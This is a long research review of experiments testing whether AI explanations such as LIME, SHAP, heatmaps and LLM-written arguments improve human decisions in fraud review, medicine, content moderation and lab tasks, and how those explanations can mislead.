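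Several members of the Alufaisan team have since tested written explanations instead of rules. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to predict whether people had a high income or whether students would pass a course, and to explain each prediction in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The 320 participants, recruited through the online research platform Prolific, saw the prediction either alone or with an explanation in one of these styles.

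The style of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy, and no style did detectably better than the prediction alone. People shown neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often, and an exploratory analysis suggested that much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions. About 30% of participants were more accurate than the AI when they saw only its predictions. The share was 31% with neutral explanations and 22.5% and 23.8% with the two persuasive styles, though these differences could be due to chance.

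Written explanations therefore seem to have helped a great deal on the LSAT but very little here. The kind of question probably matters. The answer to an LSAT question follows from the text, so a reader can test an argument for it, whereas a few facts about family background and study time can't establish that a particular student passed.

### A model that is often wrong

*Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020) used cases on which the model performed badly, so that explanations could not raise accuracy just by persuading participants to trust the model more.

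They first asked 108 Mechanical Turk workers to rate comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They then asked 480 other workers to predict how many of the first group had found each comment toxic: less than a quarter, between a quarter and a half, between a half and three-quarters, or more. They selected comments so that the model would be right about half the time according to older ratings, but it was right only 37.5% of the time according to the new ones.

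| What the worker saw | Correct predictions | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 10.2 |
| Comment with highlights but no prediction | 51.4% | 9.8 |
| Comment and prediction | 52.5% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and all the passages the model used | 52.4% | 10.0 |
| Prediction and the most toxic passage only | 52.6% | 10.7 |
| Prediction and single toxic words | 51.8% | 9.9 |

The full highlights came from the model, which selects passages of the comment and bases its prediction on them, so they didn't use LIME. The single words came from a separate linear model. None of the highlights changed accuracy significantly compared with showing only the prediction, and workers agreed with the model equally often with and without the full highlights. The researchers recruited enough people for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, so they can't rule out a smaller one.

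The full highlights saved about two seconds per comment, which cancelled the extra time people spent considering the prediction. When no prediction was shown, highlights increased the share of toxic comments that workers missed from 27.6% to 35.3%, but reduced the share of harmless comments they judged toxic from 17.9% to 13.3%. Carton and colleagues suggest that people concentrated on the highlighted text and overlooked toxic passages elsewhere. A content moderator who wants to catch as much abuse as possible might do worse with highlights even if overall accuracy stayed the same.

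Carton and colleagues suspect that highlights failed because people can easily find the offensive words themselves but have more trouble predicting how others will react to them. *BiasX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) addressed this difficulty with written explanations of the stereotype that a post implies. On toxic posts that are hard to recognise, explanations by experts improved people's performance by 7.2%, and those by GPT-3.5 improved it by 2.4%.

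Zhang and colleagues mainly used people who saw no explanation as their baseline, but they also showed some participants only which social group a post targeted. A sentence that spells out an insulting stereotype may also reveal that the post is toxic, so the gain could come partly from receiving advice. Still, these explanations give readers an interpretation that they would have to work out themselves from highlighted words.

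### What the meta-analyses found

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) pooled the results of many experiments in *A meta-analysis of the utility of explainable artificial intelligence*. They found that people did better with an AI's predictions and explanations than without any help, but they found no effect of explanations when the comparison group also saw the predictions. Marusich and colleagues cite this as the typical result for explanations based on features or rules.

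*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered a wider range of experiments, with and without explanations. It collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experimental studies, since a single study can supply several. Guo and colleagues refer to it as a meta-analysis of 370 studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Explanations did not significantly improve decisions.

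The second analysis is less direct evidence about explanations than a randomised experiment, because it mostly compares different experiments, which also differ in their tasks and models. An average close to zero could also result from large gains on some tasks and losses on others. For example, Leichtmann and colleagues (2024) reported that explanations improved people's decisions in a mushroom-picking experiment at a public art festival. Both meta-analyses appeared before the experiments with explanations by GPT-4o and ChatGPT-5.

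### Why gains appear on some tasks and not others

Some experiments measured the accuracy of people alone, the model alone, and people who saw the model's advice without an explanation. Their results suggest when an explanation is likely to raise accuracy. All figures in the table are percentages of correct decisions.

| Task | People alone | Model alone | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
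| Hotel reviews (Lai and Tan) | 51.1 | 87.0 | 61.9 | 72.5 |
| Fat content of meals (Buçinca and colleagues) | 46 | 75 | 68 | 74 |
| Beer reviews (Bansal and colleagues) | 82 | 84 | 89 | 88 |
| Toxic comments (Carton and colleagues) | 54.4 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 52.4 |

The two gains came on tasks where people were weak and the model was much stronger. Suppose a decision has two options and the model is right with probability *p*. If an explanation makes people follow correct predictions more often by an amount *a*, and wrong predictions more often by *b*, their accuracy changes by

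p × a − (1 − p) × b

An explanation that only persuades people increases their agreement with the model by the same amount when the model is right (*a*) as when it is wrong (*b*). If both increases are 10 percentage points, people's accuracy rises by 7.4 points when the model is 87% accurate, by 2 points when it is 60% accurate, and not at all when it is 50% accurate.

But *a* can be large only if people had been rejecting many correct predictions. Lai and Tan's workers in the advice-only condition scored 61.9% with a model that was right 87% of the time, so they followed at most 71% of its correct predictions. On the beer reviews, people scored 89% with a model that was right 84% of the time, so they must already have accepted at least 87% of its correct predictions. This left much less room for an explanation to help by persuading people to accept correct predictions, and most of the remaining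 improvement would have to come from spotting the model's mistakes, which is harder.

Explanations may not improve accuracy even when the AI is much more accurate than the people using it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* also describes an experiment in which 27 people solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. They got 37.0% right alone and 49.8% after seeing the answer of an AI described to them as about 76% accurate. They then saw either a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced the AI or a written explanation. Afterwards, their accuracy was 48.8%, although they had become more confident in their answers. In a staged design like this, however, people have already committed to an answer when the explanation appears.

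A second experiment with similar puzzles avoided this problem by showing everything at once to separate groups of 20 people. Those working alone got 24.6% right. The four groups with AI help got between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences between the prediction alone, heatmaps, written explanations and a list of probabilities. The AI was right on 60% of these puzzles, so most of the groups could gain little by following it more. To do much better, they would have had to solve the puzzles the AI got wrong. People with written explanations solved 16.2% of these, and people who saw the AI's probabilities solved 37.5%, but the differences between the groups were not quite statistically significant.

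## Do importance explanations help professionals in their own work?

In two experiments with professional fraud analysts, LIME and SHAP explanations did not significantly improve decisions compared with the model's score alone. Results in medicine are mixed. The clearest gains for professionals came from heatmaps that marked suspected defects on circuit boards and suspected abnormalities in chest X-rays.

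### Fraud analysts and a model in daily use

Online retailers use models to score the risk that a payment is fraudulent. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested explanations on such a system, where analysts review only the payments the model is unsure about. Six of the seven authors worked for Feedzai, which sells fraud detection, but the results reflected poorly on this kind of product, so commercial interest probably doesn't explain them.

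Three experienced analysts approved or declined 1,300 real payments, about half of them fraudulent. In the first stage, they saw only the payment's details, such as the shipping address and billing email. In the second, they also saw the model's score. In the third, they also saw the six features with the largest importance scores, computed by LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter (a method for models built from decision trees). Features that raised the risk appeared in red and those that lowered it in green.

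| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Genuine payments declined | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

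Analysts were slowest and most accurate with the data alone. Adding the score saved 15 seconds per payment but lowered their accuracy by 11 points, and adding explanations raised accuracy again by 5.5 to 8.7 points. That gain was not statistically significant, in an experiment designed to detect differences of 15 points. The 11-point drop had a p-value of 0.08, which was significant only because the researchers set their threshold at 0.10.

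Part of the drop also comes from differences in the samples. The reported rates imply that 46% of payments in the data-only stage were fraudulent, compared with 53% in the score stage. Analysts approved most payments whatever they saw, so they did better on a sample with more genuine payments. With equal shares of fraud, the gap would have been about 7 points. The explanations always came last, so practice may account for some of the recovery.

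Analysts rated LIME's explanations the least helpful for deciding faster. Jesus and colleagues suspect that its lists were too repetitive. LIME used only 34 of the 111 available features, and one feature appeared in 89.7% of its lists, so its presence does little to help an analyst tell one payment from another.

### Counting money instead of mistakes

Accuracy gives the same weight to declining a legitimate payment and approving a fraudulent one. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts, retailer and model, but measured how much money the mistakes would cost. It also kept fraud at 15%, the actual rate among reviewed payments, and let analysts escalate a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work.

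Their measure, *percent dollar regret*, is the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose:

regret = (0.8 × value of genuine payments declined + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all genuine payments)

The researchers valued a genuine customer at 4 times the payment, counting the payment itself and future purchases worth 3 times as much. Declining a genuine payment has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the future purchases, so it costs 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the payment. Approving a fraudulent payment costs 3 times its value, which covers the lost goods, card-processing charges and the risk of attracting more fraud. The researchers based these estimates partly on conversations with the analysts, and found that changing them did not alter their conclusions.

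In this invented example, analysts review 100 payments of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent. The possible revenue is 85 × $400 = $34,000.

| | Frauds approved | Genuine payments declined | Accuracy | Loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 7 | 10 | 83% | $2,900 | 8.5% |
| Score and explanation | 9 | 5 | 86% | $3,100 | 9.1% |
| Approve everything | 15 | 0 | 85% | $4,500 | 13.2% |

The explanation raises accuracy by 3 points but costs the retailer $200. Approving every payment is more accurate than using the score, but it loses the most money. Accuracy and money lost can diverge further when payments differ in size, since approving one $1,000 fraud costs more than declining 37 genuine payments of $100.

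The choice of measure also affects what the first experiment seems to show. The next table applies that experiment's shares of fraud caught and genuine payments declined to other fraud rates, on the assumption that the shares would stay the same. The regret figures also rest on the assumption that all payments have the same value.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy if 50% are fraudulent | Accuracy if 15% are fraudulent | Regret if 15% are fraudulent |
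|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 60.1% | 77.0% | 11.6% |
| Data and score | 52.7% | 72.1% | 13.8% |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.5% | 80.5% | 11.7% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.4% | 78.1% | 12.4% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.5% | 79.5% | 11.5% |

Data alone ranks first in the first column, below all three explanations in the second, and level with LIME and SHAP in the third. These figures are only a rough guide, because analysts might decline more payments if they knew that half were fraudulent. But the figures show that the headline result, that data alone is best, depends on an artificial fraud rate.

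The second experiment used 500 payments per condition and added two placebos. One showed randomly chosen features, and the other showed facts unrelated to fraud, such as the last digit of the card number.

| What the analysts saw | Regret | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Genuine payments declined | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 51.3 |
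| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 57.7 |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 62.2 |

This time the score made analysts significantly more accurate. It didn't significantly reduce regret, because they declined fewer genuine payments but caught hardly any more fraud. It saved 28 seconds per payment, but about 22 of those came from fewer escalations, which the researchers counted as ten extra minutes each.

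None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy, regret or the number of escalations compared with the score alone. LIME had the highest accuracy and the highest regret in the table, much like the explanation in the invented example, though these differences could be due to chance. SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed analysts down by a statistically significant 16 and 14 seconds.

Analysts gave the placebo explanations low ratings but performed about as well with them as with the real ones. They said they were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME and 24% with the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues had expected explanations to focus the analysts' attention, but concluded that they had mostly given the analysts more to read.

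### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Regulators hope that clinicians will use explanations to notice when a medical model is wrong. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether they do in a 2023 study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read case histories and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

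All participants saw predictions from reasonably accurate models and from models that the researchers had trained to be biased. About half also saw heatmaps showing which areas of the X-ray most influenced the prediction. One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
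|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Without any model, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and adding heatmaps recovered only about 2 of those points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may have offered some protection, but even at the top of that interval, about 4 points of the loss would remain. Some clinicians accepted the model's diagnosis even when the heatmap highlighted a bone, which should be an obvious warning to anyone diagnosing a lung infection.

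### Heatmaps that point to a fault

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) report the strongest positive results in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. In two preregistered experiments, they randomly assigned professionals to see a model's score either alone or with a heatmap.

In the first, workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected images of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective, with about ten seconds for each. The score ran from 0 to 100, and anything below 90 suggested a defect. The heatmap marked places where the board differed from a faultless one. In the second, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one lesion.

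| | Factory workers | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Total judgements | 9,600 | 5,650 |
| Model's balanced accuracy | 95.6% | 82.2% |
| Faults the model detected | 92.9% | 71.4% |
| Improvement from heatmap, in percentage points | 7.7 | 4.7 |
| 95% interval | 3.3 to 12.0 | 1.1 to 8.3 |

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the model's accuracy on faulty cases and its accuracy on faultless ones, so a model that approved everything would score 50%. Judging from the totals, 48 factory workers and 113 radiologists took part, far more people than in the fraud experiments.

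These heatmaps probably helped because workers could check them. A worker who sees only a low score knows that something may be wrong somewhere on the board. The heatmap shows where to look, and a missing component is easy to see there. This is close to what Fok and Weld mean by verification. A fraud analyst who sees a red label beside a customer's billing address has no comparable way to confirm that a payment is fraudulent.

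The heatmaps may also have helped by persuading workers to follow the model's advice. Senoner and colleagues didn't tell participants how accurate the model was, and workers who saw only a score may have ignored good advice. In Lai and Tan's experiment on hotel reviews, one sentence about the model's accuracy helped as much as highlighting did. A third group that saw the score and the model's accuracy would have shown whether the factory workers needed heatmaps.

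Heatmaps did not help as much in an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons. The surgeons read 25 brain scans and were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate when they saw the model's prediction, and 88.5% accurate when they also saw a heatmap, but the last increase was not statistically significant. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates this experiment among the more reliable studies.

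In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) found a larger benefit when professionals saw explanations after making a first decision. Eight professionals searched overnight recordings for arousals, brief sleep disruptions that help diagnose conditions such as sleep apnoea. Some explanations showed which signals had most influenced the model around each suspected arousal. When the professionals used the model to check their finished work, the version with explanations improved their detection of individual arousals by a median of about 30% compared with the version without them.

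The check took extra time, and most participants preferred the faster option of having help from the start. Seven of the eight were willing to adopt the system with minor changes or none. The version with explanations also showed the model's confidence and decision threshold, so the benefit may not have come entirely from the importance scores.

### SHAP and LIME displays in the clinic

Much of the newer evidence on SHAP in medicine measures whether clinicians accept a model's advice, not whether they were right to accept it. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), clinicians saw a model's result alone, with a SHAP chart, or with the chart and a clinical interpretation. Senior doctors moved 34% of the way from their own answer to the model's with the result alone, 57% with the chart, and 73% with the chart and interpretation. Residents moved 51% of the way with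 the result alone and 73% with the chart and interpretation.

Clinicians had mixed views of LIME in the workshops and pilot study described in *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025). They said explanations increased their trust, particularly when the listed features matched their clinical knowledge. But some found the charts confusing and too slow to use in a busy clinic, especially when they had to work out how several features combined to produce a diagnosis.

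Clinicians interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study in cardiovascular medicine, mostly liked SHAP's bars and colours. One was reassured that the top feature was the blood marker they would have guessed. Another said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is."

Some studies that compare accuracy leave out the advice-only baseline. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticize a well-known 2018 experiment for this. In it, five anaesthetists used a model with SHAP explanations to anticipate low blood oxygen during surgery. They did better with the system than without it, but none of them saw the prediction alone.

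In a newer experiment, published in *Nature Medicine*, primary care physicians and laypeople assessed medical images. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that adding explanations to the AI's recommendations could do more harm than good in some situations.

### How experts differ from lay participants

Professionals are more likely than the public to have information that the model lacks, as when a loan officer hears about an applicant's new job. Amarasinghe and colleagues mention a model that gave pneumonia patients with asthma an unreasonably low risk of death. Those patients routinely receive more intensive care, but the model had no information about this. If an explanation listed asthma as lowering the risk, a doctor who knew about the extra care would have good reason to overrule the score.

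The fraud analysts had little private information of this kind. They worked from much the same data as the model, and the researchers suspect that both picked up the same signals. The retailer's software also automatically approved 82.1% of payments and declined 3.2%, leaving analysts mainly with cases where the model was least certain. An explanation of a borderline score is likely to list reasons on both sides, which the analyst must weigh without help.

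Experts also have established ways of working. An analyst who is used to a certain fraud rate may keep approving most payments when researchers raise it to 50%. In interviews described in the 2024 version of Amarasinghe and colleagues' paper, the analysts said that at work they learn from regular feedback on their mistakes. The experiment gave them none, so they could not learn when an explanation was worth following. The analysts also wanted to know how the highlighted features related to past decisions, and wanted the screen rearranged to save them time.

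Experts in a field may not be experts in the task a study gives them. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and a doctor to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image. Clinicians normally do this by taking measurements, and none of the participants had trained to do it by eye. Their average error fell from 23.5 days alone to 15.7 days when they saw a model's estimate. It fell to 14.3 days when they also saw explanations, which compared parts of the image with images from the model's training data, but this further improvement was not significant. The model's own average error was 9.4 days.

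Participants varied widely around these averages. With explanations, one participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some participants became less accurate. Age, experience and prior opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit, but those who later called the explanations helpful had generally improved.

Such variation is a serious problem for experiments with very few experts. The fraud studies collected hundreds of decisions per condition, which makes the estimates for those three analysts more precise but doesn't show much about how a fourth would respond. The retailer had no other analysts to recruit, so the results may still be a good guide for that workplace. For other workplaces, the larger experiments with factory workers, radiologists and hospital clinicians are more informative, although they tested heatmaps on images rather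 than ranked lists of facts.

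## How do importance explanations mislead people?

Importance explanations can make a wrong prediction look well founded, lead people to conclusions that the scores don't support, and leave out facts that would have changed the decision. These harms often don't show up in average accuracy.

### Making wrong advice more convincing

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) recorded 26 people thinking aloud as they used LIME. Some guessed from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The others guessed from short online biographies which of five professions a person had. Everyone first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with a model's predictions, six of which were wrong.

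For half of the cases, participants also saw LIME's scores, as a bar chart for incomes and as ten highlighted words for biographies. For the other half, they saw the two most similar cases from the model's training data, with the model's prediction and the right answer for each.

| Correct decisions | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| With prediction and LIME | 60.6% | 64.4% |
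| With prediction and similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |
| *Model alone* | *62.5%* | *62.5%* |

With LIME, people became more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Participants who had first answered correctly alone were shown a wrong prediction with LIME's scores 31 times, and they gave up the correct answer 18 times. When the wrong prediction came with similar cases instead of LIME's scores, they gave up the correct answer 14 times out of 38.

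These numbers are small, and no one saw a prediction without an explanation. Some of the 18 would probably have switched after seeing the prediction alone, so the experiment can't show how much LIME added to the prediction's influence. The recordings do show what people were thinking when they switched. In eight of the 18 cases, participants said they had little idea of the answer and deferred to the model. In six, they agreed with the explanation. In the other four, they disagreed with the explanation, for example because the highlighted words seemed meaningless, but followed the prediction anyway.

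Participants who overruled the model relied on what Chen and colleagues call intuition, meaning beliefs they brought to the task. Some had a strong view of the answer. One knew that truck drivers who haul private goods are often well paid, and ignored a prediction that contradicted this. Others used what they knew about particular features. A participant reading about an "adjunct clinical lecturer" noticed that the model had used "university" but not "adjunct", and concluded that the person was not a professor. Participants also had ideas about the limits of AI, and discounted predictions when LIME gave a high score to gender, which suggested bias, or when a biography had an unusual format.

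LIME's highlights drew people's attention before they had formed their own view. One participant described the approach as "scan the pink, scan the blue" instead of reading more. People could also interpret what they knew about the features to fit the model's prediction. When the model predicted "professor" and LIME highlighted medical words, one participant reasoned that the person could be a medical professor and accepted the answer.

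LIME also gave people little help in spotting an unreliable prediction. Scores that are about evenly balanced in both directions might be a sign of one, but few participants noticed this balance, and it was not closely related to whether they decided correctly. The similar cases provided a much clearer signal. The model was wrong in all 23 cases where it had also misjudged both of the similar ones, and participants got 20 of them right.

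### Does it help to make people answer first?

A common explanation for overreliance is that people don't think hard enough. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos start from the psychological theory that people make most decisions by rules of thumb and only occasionally reason carefully. They argue that people form a general impression of the AI's competence and rarely study each explanation, and that the mere presence of an explanation can improve that impression.

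If that is right, designers should interrupt the habit. A *cognitive forcing function* is a step added at the moment of decision to make someone think, such as a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" in medicine. Buçinca and colleagues tested three. People either answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button if they wanted to see it.

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Its explanations gave the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each suggested replacement. They describe the replacements rather than the model's reasoning, although the researchers intended them to be comparable to SHAP explanations. The table shows how often people picked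 the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | With a forcing function added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing functions recovered almost half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions, but they didn't significantly improve overall accuracy. The AI was right about three-quarters of the meals, and the figures imply that people's accuracy on those meals fell from roughly 72% to 67%. The three forcing functions did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first over waiting. It also didn't test advice without explanations, so the fall from 49% to 8% can't be attributed to the explanations alone.

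Kokje and colleagues (2026) report a similar trade-off in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*: delaying the AI's advice and showing it selectively can reduce overreliance, but people then also disregard correct advice more often. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested a gentler method, giving people only part of an explanation so that they have to work out the rest. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions.

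Forcing can also fail completely. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a review of this research, cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias caused by the AI's recommendations, particularly among people low in *need for cognition*, a personality trait reflecting how much someone enjoys effortful thinking.

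Buçinca and colleagues had found signs of the same problem. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct substitutions from 2% to 11% among people high in need for cognition. Among those low in it, the share rose only from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. However, both groups got much better at identifying the ingredient to remove, so forcing also helped people who are less inclined to think. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, treats this variation between users as an unsolved problem for designers.

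*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) raises a more basic objection. Forcing makes people engage with the explanation, but the explanation covers only the option that the machine recommends, so engaging with it more closely doesn't help someone who doubts the recommendation to judge the alternatives. The LIME recordings support this objection. People who are thinking aloud can hardly ignore the explanation, yet they often followed wrong predictions, sometimes after finding fault with the reasons.

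### Making advice cheap to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, see overreliance as a choice rather than a built-in bias. On their account, people weigh the effort of checking the AI against what they stand to gain from a right answer. A simple version of the idea is that checking is worthwhile when

q × d × B > c

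where *q* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would turn its wrong answer into a right one, *B* is the value of being right and *c* is the effort. Suppose the AI is wrong one time in five and a check always works. If a right answer earns 50 cents, checking is worth 10 cents. If it earns one cent, checking is worth a fifth of a cent, and most people would reasonably not bother.

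The researchers tested their account in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to decide which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI suggested one. In some conditions, the screen also highlighted the AI's path. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

Highlighting the path reduced overreliance and raised accuracy in large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which take a long time to solve, but it did not detectably reduce overreliance in small and medium mazes. Some people instead got the path in words ("left, up, right" and so on), which is tedious to follow. They relied on wrong suggestions about as much as people who saw no explanation. In another study, a bonus of 50 cents per maze led to less overreliance than a bonus of one cent.

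Another version coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall, and overreliance fell to zero. Only 15 people saw this version, but the result is evidence against the idea that people can't help following a machine, because they stopped once they could see that it was wrong.

This is good evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance without a forcing function. It doesn't show that LIME does so, because importance scores rarely expose a mistake as clearly as a path through a wall does. Highlighted words take little effort to read, so *c* is low, but *d* is low too. Using a forcing function to make people check wouldn't make the check more likely to succeed.

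The account also fits some later results. In the experiment with law-school admission questions, people corrected more of the AI's mistakes when ChatGPT-5 gave them an argument to check against the text. *AI Watchdog* also cites evidence that complete solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers more than partial ones did. A complete solution probably leaves the person less to work out, which would make it easier to check. If so, withholding part of an explanation to make people think may also make mistakes harder to find.

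### Reading too much into the scores

People can also be misled when the prediction is right and the scores are accurate. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues asked 200 people in the UK what they could conclude from four types of explanation. Most participants knew little or nothing about machine learning. The models predicted a person's risk of a chronic disease from up to seven measurements, including glucose, insulin and body-mass index.

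- *Feature importance* was a bar chart of how much the model relied on each measurement overall.
- A *decision surface* was a map of how one person's prediction would change if two measurements changed.
- A *counterfactual* was a sentence describing a small change that would have lowered the person's predicted risk.
- *Model architecture* was the model itself, as an equation or a decision tree.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. Only one of the statements could be judged true or false from the explanation. For example, the bar chart showed whether glucose mattered more than age, but not whether a higher body-mass index would raise the predicted risk, because the bars showed only how much each feature mattered, not the direction of its effect.

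| Explanation | Correct on the statement it settled |
|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% |
| Feature importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| Model architecture | 50% |

People did much worse on statements that the explanations didn't give enough information to judge. With counterfactuals, only 39% recognised that they couldn't tell, compared with the 33% expected from choosing at random among the three answers. Significantly fewer recognised this with the other three explanations. People understood the decision surface and the bar chart best, but these were also among the explanations they most often read too much into.

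The researchers used simple models whose explanations were exact, so the errors came from the readers, not the scores. But the test may exaggerate the problem. "Impossible to infer" was the right answer to half of the statements, and participants chose it less than a quarter of the time, perhaps because they assumed that a quiz question has a definite answer. They may also have answered from general knowledge, since many people know that a high body-mass index is unhealthy. In practice, though, people may misread charts in just this way. They see that body-mass index matters, supply the direction of the effect themselves, and feel as if they had read it from the chart.

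Unlike the hotel-review highlights, LIME's charts show direction, which prevents this mistake. But the impossibility theorems for SHAP show that even a score with a sign doesn't reliably indicate what would happen if the feature changed slightly. Such a score is an even weaker guide to causes. For example, someone reading an explanation from the pneumonia model might wrongly conclude that asthma protects patients. Xuan and colleagues asked only about the models, so their results don't show how often people draw conclusions about causes.

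People can also take the numbers too literally. Participants in the LIME recordings sometimes objected that a feature's weight was too high or too low, though they had no way of knowing the correct value. These objections sometimes led them to reject good advice. When participants had answered correctly on their own and the model was also correct, LIME users still ended up with the wrong answer 6 out of 95 times, compared with 0 out of 88 for people shown similar cases instead.

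### Leaving out what matters

A short list of features can be accurate and still omit the fact that should decide the case. Readers are unlikely to notice, because a missing feature looks the same as an unimportant one. This may have happened in the toxic-comment experiment, where people who saw highlights without a prediction missed more of the toxic comments.

LIME scored individual words and table entries, so it could not show whether the model used some of the cues that participants in the LIME recordings relied on. They judged incomes partly by career stage, which they worked out from age, education and occupation together. They judged biographies by phrases, writing style and the kinds of journals mentioned.

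An explanation can mislead people through what its designer leaves out. In *How do I fool you?* (2020), Lakkaraju and Bastani raised users' trust in an untrustworthy model by choosing which explanation to show them. Careful reading offers little protection, because a reader can understand everything in an explanation without knowing what is missing.

Xuan and colleagues doubt that telling people what each explanation leaves out would keep them from being misled, because the list would be very long and people might not know how to apply it. They suggest combining explanations that fill each other's gaps. For example, showing a chart of feature importance with a counterfactual could stop people from guessing at importance from the counterfactual alone. They did not test this, and it would give people more to read.

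Showing the decisive fact may not be enough either. Some clinicians accepted a biased model's diagnosis even when the heatmap highlighted a bone. The blue path in the maze worked better because it marked the mistake itself, which the software could do since it knew where the walls were. A designer using LIME doesn't know which predictions are wrong, but can at least show how the model did on similar cases with known answers, which helped people in the LIME recordings.

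### Why satisfaction ratings miss these errors

Developers often evaluate an explanation by asking users whether it is clear, helpful or trustworthy. Users who have been misled usually don't know it, so they answer as if the explanation had worked. In real use, people may not learn the right answer for months, if ever, so their ratings mostly reflect how the explanation felt to use.

How easy people find an explanation is a particularly poor guide to whether they understand it. Xuan and colleagues' participants rated the bar chart easier to understand than the counterfactual, though they misread it more often. Those who misread the bar chart were also more confident than those who recognised its limits, so they would have scored higher on a survey that asked people how sure they were of their understanding.

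Preferences can also be a poor guide to which explanation helps people decide better. Among the participants in the LIME recordings, 11 preferred LIME's scores, 10 preferred similar cases and five had no preference. Seven of the 11 who preferred LIME had made better decisions with similar cases. Some liked that highlights guided their attention or sped up their reading, but these same effects kept people from forming their own view.

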